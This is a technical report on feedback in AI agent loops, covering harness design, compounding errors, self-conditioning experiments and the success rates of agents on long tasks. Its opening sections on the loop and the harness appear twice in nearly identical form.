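# Feedback risks when an AI agent's tool outputs become its next input

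## How an agent loop feeds tool outputs back to the model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money itself, but it can write a request to do so in an agreed format. A surrounding program reads the request, runs the matching tool, such as a database query or a payment service, and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request with that result in its input. This cycle is the agent loop, and whatever a tool returns is its tool output, whether that is data, an error message, a status report or a web page. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The best-known examples, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write software.

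An agent loop is a feedback system in the engineering sense, because each tool output becomes part of the model's next input. This lets the agent try a different command when one fails, but it also means the agent may build on a wrong result.

### The loop in eight lines

Without its optional parts, the program around the model comes to roughly this:

```
1  context = instructions + tool_descriptions + task
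2  for turn in 1..limit:
3      reply = call_model(context)
4      if reply requests no tool:
5          return reply
6      output = run_tool(reply.request)
7      context = context + reply + output
8  return "stopped: limit reached"
```

Line 1 builds the context, which is all the text the model receives in a call. It starts with the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the task. Line 2 opens the loop and caps the number of turns. Each turn consists of one model call and any tool calls it requests. Line 3 sends the whole context to the model. If the reply contains no tool request, lines 4 and 5 treat it as the final answer and end the run. Otherwise, line 6 runs the tool, line 7 adds the model's reply and the tool output to the context, and the program goes back to line 3. The program reaches line 8 only when the turns run out.

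*How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the output shows three failures. On the second, it reads the program file and the test file. On the third, it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its next reply is text with no tool request, so the loop stops.

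The feedback happens in line 7. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that Codex keeps every request to the model stateless, so each request has to include the whole conversation so far, and the old input is an exact prefix of the new one. In a run of twenty turns, a tool output from turn 2 therefore goes into the model eighteen more times, whether it was right or wrong. An agent can also affect its later inputs by changing the outside world. If it deletes a file at turn 5, a directory listing at turn 6 will be different, but that change reaches the model only when a tool output puts it into the context.

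Bolin concedes that because the context grows with each turn, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the text sent over the whole run. The provider can reuse earlier computation to keep the cost of running the model closer to linear, but this doesn't shorten the context, and every model has a maximum input. Most harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop almost identical to the eight lines, except that it checks after each tool output whether the context has passed the threshold for compaction. The summary loses some information, and Anthropic warns that this may include specific instructions from early in a conversation. It advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software inserts again into every request. In Codex the compacted context includes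 an encrypted item, which makes it harder to check later what the model was working from.

### What belongs to the harness

Everything in the eight lines except the model call is the harness, the ordinary software that builds the context, runs the tools and determines whether the loop continues. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses nearly the same formula and draws the consequence that matters most for feedback, which is that the harness, not the model, determines what the agent can perceive.

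Others define "harness" more strictly. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The eight lines above have such a control, the limit in line 2, but they don't meet the definition because they accumulate history without selecting what to keep. De Macedo would class them as a naive wrapper, brittle on long tasks. The broader usage seems more practical for people reading code, because a reviewer has to be able to name and discuss a loop that lacks one of these parts.

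## How an agent loop feeds tool outputs back to the model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money itself, but it can write a request to do so in an agreed format. The surrounding program runs the matching tool, such as a database query or a payment service, and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then writes its next request. This cycle is the agent loop, and whatever a tool returns is its tool output, whether data, an error message, a status report or a web page. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The best-known examples write software, among them Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

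Each tool output becomes part of the model's next input, so the agent loop is a feedback system in the engineering sense. The feedback lets an agent try a different command when one fails, but it can also lead the agent to build on a wrong result.

### The loop in eight lines

Without its optional parts, the program around the model comes to roughly this:

```
1  context = instructions + tool_descriptions + task
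2  for turn in 1..limit:
3      reply = call_model(context)
4      if reply requests no tool:
5          return reply
6      output = run_tool(reply.request)
7      context = context + reply + output
8  return "stopped: limit reached"
```

Line 1 builds the context, which is all the text the model receives in each call. It starts with the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the task. Line 2 opens the loop and caps the number of turns. Each turn consists of one model call and the tool calls the model requests. Line 3 sends the whole context to the model. If the reply contains no tool request, lines 4 and 5 treat it as the final answer and end the run. Otherwise, line 6 runs the tool, line 7 adds the reply and the tool output to the context, and the program returns to line 3. It reaches line 8 only when the turns run out.

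Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's agent software, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. On the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the output shows three failures. On the second, it requests the program file and the test file. On the third, it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The model's next reply is plain text with no tool request, so the loop stops.

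The feedback happens in line 7. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex keeps every request to the model stateless, so each one must include the conversation so far, and the old input is an exact prefix of the new one. In a run of twenty turns, a tool output from turn 2 therefore goes into the model eighteen more times, whether it was right or wrong. The agent can also affect its later inputs by changing the outside world. If it deletes a file at turn 5, a directory listing at turn 6 will be different, but that change reaches the model only when a tool output puts it into the context.

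The context grows with each turn, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total text sent over the run. Bolin says the provider can keep the cost of running the model linear by reusing earlier computation, but this doesn't shorten the context, and every model has a maximum input. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop very close to the eight lines, with an extra step after each tool output to check whether the context has passed the threshold for compaction. The summary loses some information. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software inserts into every request. In Codex, the compacted context includes an encrypted item, which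 makes it harder to review later what the model was working from.

### What belongs to the harness

Everything in the eight lines except the model is the harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's context, runs the tools and determines whether the loop continues. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses the relation as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses nearly the same formula and concludes that the harness, not the model, determines what the agent can perceive, which is the consequence that matters most for feedback.

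*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The eight lines don't meet this definition. The limit in line 2 is a control because it holds whatever the model writes, but the code keeps adding to the history without selecting what to keep. De Macedo would class it as a naive wrapper, brittle on long tasks. The broader usage is more practical for a reviewer, who also needs a word for loops that lack one of these parts.

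*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that at every step the harness should ideally give the model everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading. No harness can fully do this, because it would have to recognise a misleading tool output before the model read it.

Vendors also define "turn" differently. Anthropic uses the word for one round trip, described above, while Bolin uses it for everything from a user's message to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A cap of thirty turns therefore hardly limits an agent under Bolin's definition, but is a real constraint under Anthropic's.

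Long before language models, designers of robots and other artificial agents described them as perceiving, reasoning and acting in turn. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents in the same terms. Lines 1 and 7 are the perceiving steps, line 3 is the reasoning and line 6 is the acting. The fit is imperfect because a robot's camera delivers its picture whatever the robot does next, while a language-model agent mostly perceives through tools that the model has selected and supplied with arguments. If the model chooses a query badly, the tool returns accurate information about the wrong thing.

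### Open and closed loops

Engineers call a system an open loop if it carries out a plan without using the results to adjust it. A lawn sprinkler on a timer, for example, runs for twenty minutes at six in the morning even if it is raining. In a closed loop, the result of each action helps determine the next. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The eight lines describe a closed loop, because the model receives tool outputs before it chooses what to do next. The agent would be an open loop if it wrote all its tool calls in advance and software ran them without returning anything.

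A closed loop is not necessarily stable. In a thermostat, the returning signal makes the error smaller, which is called correcting feedback. A microphone held near its own loudspeaker produces amplifying feedback, in which an error on one pass makes further error more likely, or larger, on the next. The microphone picks up a faint noise, the amplifier makes it louder, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks up the louder noise. If the sound returns at 1.2 times its former strength on each pass, it is about six times as strong after ten passes, and it keeps growing until the amplifier reaches its maximum output. With the same equipment but the microphone a few steps farther away, the sound might return at 0.8 times its strength on each pass, leaving only about a tenth of it after ten passes.

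An agent loop can behave in either way, sometimes within a single run. It lacks two things that keep a thermostat accurate: a fixed target in the same units as the measurement, and a thermometer that works independently of the thermostat's switching. The model can detect an error from a tool output only if the output contains something the model can compare with the task. Unlike the failing tests in Anthropic's example, many outputs contain nothing of this kind.

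### ReAct and the reasons for closing the loop

The pattern that most present-day agents follow goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, whose title joins "reasoning" and "acting". They wrote the context at step *t* as a list of everything observed and done so far:

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Here each *o* is an observation (what this report calls a tool output), each *a* is an action, and the model chooses *aₜ* given the context *cₜ*. The paper adds written thoughts as a further kind of action. A thought doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. It joins the context, where it can guide later steps as a plan, a note on progress, or a conclusion from the last search.

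Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. For the main comparisons, they gave it no further training, only a few worked examples in its prompt. On two sets of factual tasks, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and FEVER (claims to verify), the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page and submit an answer. The other two sets of tasks were ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The figures below are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks, and those for ALFWorld come from the best of six prompts.

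| Method | Observations returned? | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | No | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | Yes | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | Yes | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

The jump from 45 to 71 measures what written thoughts add to a loop that was already closed, since the acting-only agent also received observations. It is not quite proof that feedback works, though readers often take it that way. The comparison between the first and last rows does bear on closing the loop, and its results are mixed, with a gain of 4.6 points on FEVER and a loss of 2 on HotpotQA.

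The paper's better evidence for feedback comes from 200 HotpotQA runs that Yao and colleagues read by hand, half of them successes and half failures. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. Searches that returned nothing useful caused 23% of ReAct's failures, and Yao and colleagues remark that such a search derails the model and makes recovery hard. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of the reasoning-only failures.

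Among those reasoning errors, they report one frequent pattern specific to ReAct, in which the model repeats its previous thoughts and actions and cannot stop, but they don't count it separately. In a footnote, they suspect the decoding method, which always took the most probable next word, and suggest that a wider search over continuations might help, though they did not test this. The context may also be a cause, since the repeated steps become part of the next input. Later work on self-conditioning (a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes) makes that suspicion reasonable. Whatever the cause, the first well-known closed loop for language models was already prone to repetition. Letting it run longer was little use, since fewer than 1% of the HotpotQA runs that ended in a correct answer took as many as seven steps. The best score on that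 task, 35.1, came from stopping any run that had no answer after seven steps and using a majority vote among reasoning-only answers instead.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, later disputed the explanation of the ALFWorld gains. When they moved all the thoughts in the worked examples from between the actions to one block at the start, three of the four models they tested improved, with GPT-4 going from 23.3% to 43.3%. Success fell sharply when the examples showed a different kind of household task from the one the agent was given. They conclude that success depends mostly on how closely the examples resemble the task. Their claim that empty filler thoughts do about as well as real ones is less secure, since Claude Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30% with filler. The dispute concerns the thoughts, not the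 need for observations. An agent in ALFWorld can see what is in a cupboard only after going to it, so without observations it would be guessing.

These models are all old now, and their numbers are of historical interest, but the practical reason for closing the loop still holds. Willison observes that coding agents can usually recover from their initial mistakes because they run the command, see the error and try again. He bases this on experience, not measurement. He recommends the method for problems with clear success criteria, like the thermostat's, and above all where automated tests exist.

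### A refund agent over four turns

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has four tools, which open the next refund request, look up an order by its number, issue a payment to the card used for an order, and send e-mail. Its instructions are to refund the full price of any faulty item and confirm by e-mail to the address on the order. The first two tools only read data, while the payment and e-mail tools have external effects, which are changes outside the agent's own state.

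A customer writes that the $38 kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked. In one run, the model copies the order number correctly into its lookup request, but in the other it swaps the last two digits and requests order 4417, which is a different customer's order for a $380 coffee machine.

| Turn | Tool | Run with the correct lookup | Run with the wrong lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open request | Cracked kettle, order 4471 | Cracked kettle, order 4471 |
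| 2 | Look up order | 4471: kettle, $38, this customer | 4417: coffee machine, $380, another customer |
| 3 | Issue payment | $38 to this customer; "paid" | $380 to the other customer; "paid" |
| 4 | Send e-mail | Confirmation to this customer; "sent" | Confirmation to the other customer; "sent" |

In both runs a fifth model call then reports the case closed, requests no tool, and the loop ends.

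Every tool in the right-hand column worked. The lookup returned a true record, the payment went through, and the e-mail arrived. The model made no further mistakes after turn 2, since the payment and the e-mail follow correctly from the record in the context. The outputs "paid" and "sent" are also accurate, and they make the context look increasingly like that of a well-handled case. The word "kettle" from turn 1 is still in the context at turn 3, so the model may well catch the mismatch. If it does so before the payment, the loop has corrected itself, but one turn later $380 is already on a stranger's card. If the agent has been handling requests all morning, compaction may have removed the word "kettle" from the context.

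If the model instead drops a digit and asks for order 447, which does not exist, the lookup returns an error. Common agent software passes such an error to the model instead of crashing. Strands Agents, an open toolkit for building agents, does so explicitly to give the model a chance to recover. The model receives "no such order", finds the right number in the request and looks it up, and the customer gets her $38. Here the feedback corrects the mistake, whereas in the earlier case it amplified an equally careless one because the wrong number happened to belong to a real order.

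Errors spread differently in an agent loop than in a fixed script that runs once from top to bottom. If the script's steps don't read one another's results, a wrong lookup makes only one line of the log wrong. In this loop, the wrong lookup set the amount, recipient and address for everything that followed.

A script without loops ends at its last line, while an agent loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools or something else stops it. Anthropic's software doesn't cap turns or spending unless the developer sets a cap. A cap helps only if it is an effective bound, meaning a limit that is enforced outside the model's judgement and covers the whole path being repeated.

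It also changes where a person can step in. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists deciding when validation runs and when execution may stop among the harness's tasks, and the same software determines when a person can intervene. By default, tool outputs go straight back to the model, so a developer has to build in a pause. Stopping the run entirely requires a stop signal that the harness itself responds to. The natural place for a pause is between lines 3 and 6 of the pseudocode, after the model has written its request but before anything has happened. A harness that waits there for a person's decision has an approval gate. In the refund case, the gate belongs just before turn 3 and should show the customer's message beside the order record, because an approver who sees only "pay $380 for order 4417" can't tell that the customer bought a kettle.

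## Estimating how errors grow over many turns

If each of the refund agent's four turns has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole case has about a 96% chance of being right, which a shop might accept. But a coding agent may run for hundreds of turns, and a 1% error rate can then ruin most runs or hardly any, depending on how a mistake affects later turns.

### Independent errors

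The simplest estimate treats turns as separate throws of a loaded die. If a turn succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *t* turns without an error is *p*ᵗ. To find how long a run can be before its chance of success falls to some level *s*, set *p*ᵗ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For *s* = 0.5, this gives about 69 turns at *p* = 0.99 and 693 turns at *p* = 0.999. Stricter levels of *s* make the run much shorter.

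| Accuracy per turn | Turns at 50% success | Turns at 90% success | Turns at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy allow much longer runs. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single answers, but it makes the run ten times as long. The columns on the right are less encouraging, because a team that needs 99 good runs in 100 can trust an agent with 99% accuracy for only one turn.

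The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that accuracy is the same at every turn, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs an error, so a single error makes the run fail. Real agents violate both assumptions. The formula underestimates their chance of success when they repair errors and overestimates it when one error makes later errors more likely.

### Adding recovery and amplification

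Suppose that at each turn the agent's work is either in a correct state or in a wrong one. A correct state goes wrong with probability *e* per turn, and the agent repairs a wrong state with probability *r* per turn. In the long run the two flows have to balance. If *w* is the share of turns spent in a wrong state, then *e*(1 − *w*) = *rw*, which gives

*w* = *e* / (*e* + *r*)

With *e* = 0.01, the agent spends about 5% of its turns in a wrong state if *r* = 0.2, and 33% if *r* = 0.02. It makes new mistakes at the same rate in both cases, but takes an average of five turns to correct one in the first case and fifty in the second. A short test would understate the difference, because an agent with *r* = 0.02 that starts out correct has only about a 15% chance of being wrong at turn 20.

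This share differs from the chance of a clean run, which is still 0.99ᵗ. When an agent is editing a program, the final state usually matters most, so repair helps a lot. Repair helps the refund agent much less once the payment has gone out.

Amplification needs a separate model. Let the chance of an error at any turn be *a* + *b* × (the share of past turns that were wrong). Here *a* is the error rate with a clean record, and *b* expresses how heavily the record weighs. If the share settles at *x*, then *x* = *a* + *bx*, so

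*x* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

With *a* = 0.01, the long-run share is 2% at *b* = 0.5, 10% at *b* = 0.9, and 100% at *b* = 0.99. The share can approach these values very slowly. At *b* = 0.9, it averages about 4% after 100 turns and only about 5% after 1,000. Individual runs also vary widely, because a mistake on turn 1 puts the share at 100% and, at *b* = 0.9, raises the chance of a mistake on turn 2 to 91%. A few short runs could therefore give almost any estimate of *b*.

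Both models are illustrations, and their numbers don't come from any agent. *When to Intervene?* (2026) measured recovery using pairs of errors within the same run. Agents recovered by themselves from 56.8% of the later errors. They recovered from 76.0% when the later error was the same type as the earlier one and 47.5% when it was a different type. The paper attributes the higher same-type rate to experience with the earlier recovery. Some types of error may also be easier to recover from and make up much of the same-type group.

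Those percentages can't be used as *r*, because *r* is a chance per turn. But they do point to a weakness in the recovery model, in which the agent eventually repairs every error. If the other 43% of errors are permanent, an agent that errs on 1% of its turns would make a permanent error within about 160 turns in half of its runs, however quickly it repaired the rest.

### What imitation learning adds

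Robotics researchers encountered compounding errors well before language models became useful. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, such as a driver's. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the penalty for the program's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. If the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, then over *T* steps its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as ε*T*².

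At each of the *T* steps, the program has a chance ε of making its first mistake. That mistake takes the car to the edge of the lane, where the expert never drove, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there. In the worst case, the program gets every remaining step wrong, which may be nearly *T* steps. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 bad steps, while independent errors would produce 0.1. At 200 steps, the bound is 40.

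In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, the researchers record the situations it gets into, and the expert labels each with the right action. The researchers add these examples to the training data, train the learner again and repeat. The total error then grows only in proportion to *T*, provided that an expert could recover from one wrong step with little further error. The method helps because the training data now includes situations that the learner gets itself into, such as being at the edge of the lane.

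A language model's early training leaves a similar gap. The model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in an agent loop it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues trace one solution to Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues, who proposed using reinforcement learning in 2015. The model then trains on its own outputs and can be rewarded for correcting an earlier mistake. The quadratic bound is a worst case, however, and experiments are needed to show whether language models come near it.

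### The running-sum experiment

Ordinary agent runs are poor evidence of how errors grow, because a hard task produces errors early and late alike. Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is equally easy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge. The researchers tested Qwen3 models from Alibaba and Gemma3 models from Google, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). The models had to answer without written reasoning.

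All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having gotten every total right. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give that result, but the models started higher than that, and their accuracy on single turns fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so old mistakes carried forward don't by themselves explain the fall. When the researchers tested looking up numbers and adding them separately, the models made almost no errors. The errors came from keeping a total up to date while doing both.

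The context was getting longer, and models often do worse on long inputs, but it was also filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these two possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1, so length alone must account for that loss. Raising the share of wrong answers in the history while keeping its length the same lowered accuracy further, an effect called self-conditioning. Because nothing else changed, the experiment is good evidence that the errors themselves caused the further drop.

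Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Three very large ones, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model produces a likely continuation of its context, and a column of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. In terms of the amplification model, more parameters reduced *a* but did not eliminate *b*.

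Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, by contrast, were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning had trained them to write out their reasoning before answering. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the models favor correct answers over plausible continuations. They also point out that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts fresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models could work out the answer again each turn because the dictionary and every word so far were still in the context. After compaction, an agent may no longer have the information it needs to do this.

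Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step was not enough to stop them from self-conditioning. Instructing them to check the previous total before continuing helped in the early turns, but the checks used up the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The same instruction barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

A Gemma3 model with 12 billion parameters stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and the fewer turns they kept, the longer it stayed accurate. They point out that this suits a task where the only history the model needs is the latest total. A refund agent with the same limit would soon lose the customer's complaint from its context.

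Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Each step has one right answer, and their measure of a successful run gives no credit for correcting an error. No tool ever reports that the total is wrong, so the experiment includes the feedback that amplifies errors in agent loops but leaves out most of the feedback that corrects them. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between about 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they admit these judgements are subjective.

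### Tests on other tasks

Several papers from 2026 report the same tendency elsewhere. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers in the context as if the model had given them, and accuracy fell by 37% on average. When the wrong answer came as a suggestion from the user, it fell by 39%. In a test on three open-weight models, performance got worse as the number of earlier mistaken turns rose. The paper's method is close to the injection method of Sinha and colleagues, and its results extend the finding to tasks such as coding and spatial reasoning.

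*HalluHard* (2026) provides less direct evidence. On tasks where a model must support its claims with citations, the rate of invented or unsupported content rose in later turns, which the paper attributes to self-conditioning. The same faulty citations often reappeared turn after turn, which supports that explanation, but the longer contexts in later turns could also account for part of the rise.

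Results for thinking models conflict. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that in long answers made up of many checkable items, an item was less likely to be right when more of the earlier items were wrong. Reasoning models were far more accurate overall, but they lacked resilience to earlier mistakes, as ordinary models did. Coding tasks were a partial exception. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the difficulty of the question, because a hard question will produce clusters of wrong items even if none of them causes another. The errors also occur within one long answer, where no software removes the reasoning between turns. The two findings may therefore both be true. Still, the favorable result for thinking comes from one model family on one artificial task, and a developer who relies on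 it with a newer model ought to repeat the test, which takes little more than editing a saved history and running the next turn many times.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examines which part of a long task goes wrong, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. The model works through a ledger of 400 records, writing one line for each with a running count of records, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. If the code has appeared before, the model has to report a duplicate instead. Its own answers, right or wrong, stay in its history. Serval scored duplicate recognition, processing of the current record and the counter separately over 20 runs of Qwen3-8B without thinking, and repeated the runs on a second machine.

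| Component | Errors on the first machine |
|---|---|
| Recognising duplicates | 0.19% of steps before step 200, 1.1% after |
| Processing the current record | Between 0.37% and 0.49% of steps throughout |
| Running counter | None in 8,000 steps |

The rates for duplicates and for processing count only a run's first error of that kind. The rate for duplicates rose because the work became harder. Serval compared repeats of codes seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, which occur in both halves of the run, and the model missed these no more often in the second half. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps back, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as old. A developer who plots error rate against turn number would see a rising line and could easily blame self-conditioning.

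Serval then changed one of the model's past answers so that its count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When he put the true count in front of every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number, typically after one step. In the recovery model, that single line of accurate text raised *r* from about zero to nearly one.

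A single reminder was much less reliable than one before every message. Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message and supplied the true count once, after the first error. The irrelevant text alone broke the counter in 15 of 20 runs. Of the 15 runs that could be compared, five never recovered, four recovered and stayed correct, and four recovered but later relapsed. The other two recovered too briefly or too late to tell much. No run went wrong with a reminder before every message, but 19 of 20 had errors when neutral filler of the same length replaced the reminder.

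These results come from one small model and a trivial counter, and the experimenter supplied the true count. A real harness would need to get that count from a trustworthy source, such as a database. Adding more text doesn't necessarily make errors less likely. In a small test, all eight runs that repeated the task's rules before every record produced a duplicate error within 25 steps.

### A bound that grows only linearly

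In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) claim to rule out exponential growth of errors over successive tool calls, which seems to contradict the discussion above. They give each call's response a distortion score between 0 and 1, based partly on missing or incorrect facts and partly on how far its meaning is from the reference answer. The total over *T* calls then grows linearly, and its deviation from the expected value grows only with the square root of *T*.

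The proof tracks the best forecast of the final total during the run. This forecast is a martingale, meaning that its revisions average zero. If no single response can move the forecast by more than a fixed amount, a standard inequality limits how far the final total is likely to stray from the initial forecast. That fixed amount depends mainly on the assumption that a response's influence shrinks by a constant factor with every later step. With a factor of 0.7, the influence is below 5% of its original size after nine steps, which is the basis for the advice to check the agent against an authoritative source about every nine steps.

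That assumption looks doubtful for self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues measured it. In their running-sum task, the whole record of past errors affects turn 100, and in Serval's ledger one false count persisted to the end of the run. Fan and colleagues didn't really test the assumption, because they set the rate of decay themselves when they generated the chains of queries, then recovered roughly the same value from the results. Their tools returned fixed, stored responses, their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their chains were 10 to 60 calls long.

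The headline claim of linear growth is also weaker than it sounds, because each score is at most 1, so the total over *T* calls can't exceed *T* under any assumption. For Qwen2-7B, the total after ten calls was 5.26, compared with a calculated upper limit of 9.15 and a largest possible value of 10. That is an average distortion of about 0.5 per call, which is too high to be reassuring for an agent that issues payments. Fan and colleagues also report that one setting reduced distortion by 80%, but that setting only changes how the two parts of the score are weighted, so the agent's behavior stays the same.

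Linear growth describes the expected number of errors, while *p*ᵗ is the chance of a run with none, so the two are compatible. With independent errors at 1% per turn, the expected number of errors rises from 1 after 100 turns to 2 after 200, and the chance of an error-free run falls from 37% to 13%. Even in the amplification model, errors grow linearly once the share of wrong turns has settled, but at a steeper rate. A developer has to decide which quantity matters. Two errors in 200 turns may be tolerable for a research summary, but a payment agent needs an error-free run.

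### Half-lives and the success rates of real agents

The independent-error formula can be checked against actual agents using results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR published results for 170 tasks, along with the time each one takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits these results about as well as METR's own curve. This is the same formula with minutes in place of turns, and it gives each agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

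The model predicts that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those results, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought that was close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The people METR tested did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because they corrected their mistakes.

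Hamilton (2026) objected that a constant rate was "mechanistically implausible", since a task of two days differs in kind from one of two hours. He fitted a Weibull curve, a standard model of lifetimes with an extra parameter, κ, that lets the failure rate rise or fall. The chance of success at length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*c*)^κ), where *c* sets the time scale. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a κ below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord accepted this and withdrew the constant rate. He wrote that agents do better than his model predicts on tasks longer than their half-life and worse on shorter ones.

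The correction matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks, it should be 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes under a constant rate. With κ = 0.7, which is inside Hamilton's range, that task length falls to about a minute and a half.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind can't support the conclusion that agents get safer the further they get into a task. Ord had already noted in a footnote that this might be so. If half the tasks carry a constant failure rate of 10% per minute and the other half a constant 1%, average success is about 64% on ten-minute tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 16% at forty minutes, but the actual average is 34%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. The failure rate therefore appears to fall, even though it is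 constant within every task.

Zhao avoids this problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance that two ten-minute runs both succeed equals the chance that one twenty-minute run does. That holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for their average. If the rate rises during a task, the two short runs have the better chance, as they usually did in METR's data. For all five leading models in the older release, Zhao's estimates from runs launched at separate times pointed to a rising rate, and there was no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in either release.

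This result is only suggestive. In the newer release, it holds for nine of ten leading models when Zhao uses all tasks, but for none of them when he uses only the tasks that METR timed with real people. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute. Zhao acknowledges that a rising rate might come from compounding errors or simply from tasks whose difficulty grows faster than the time people need for them.

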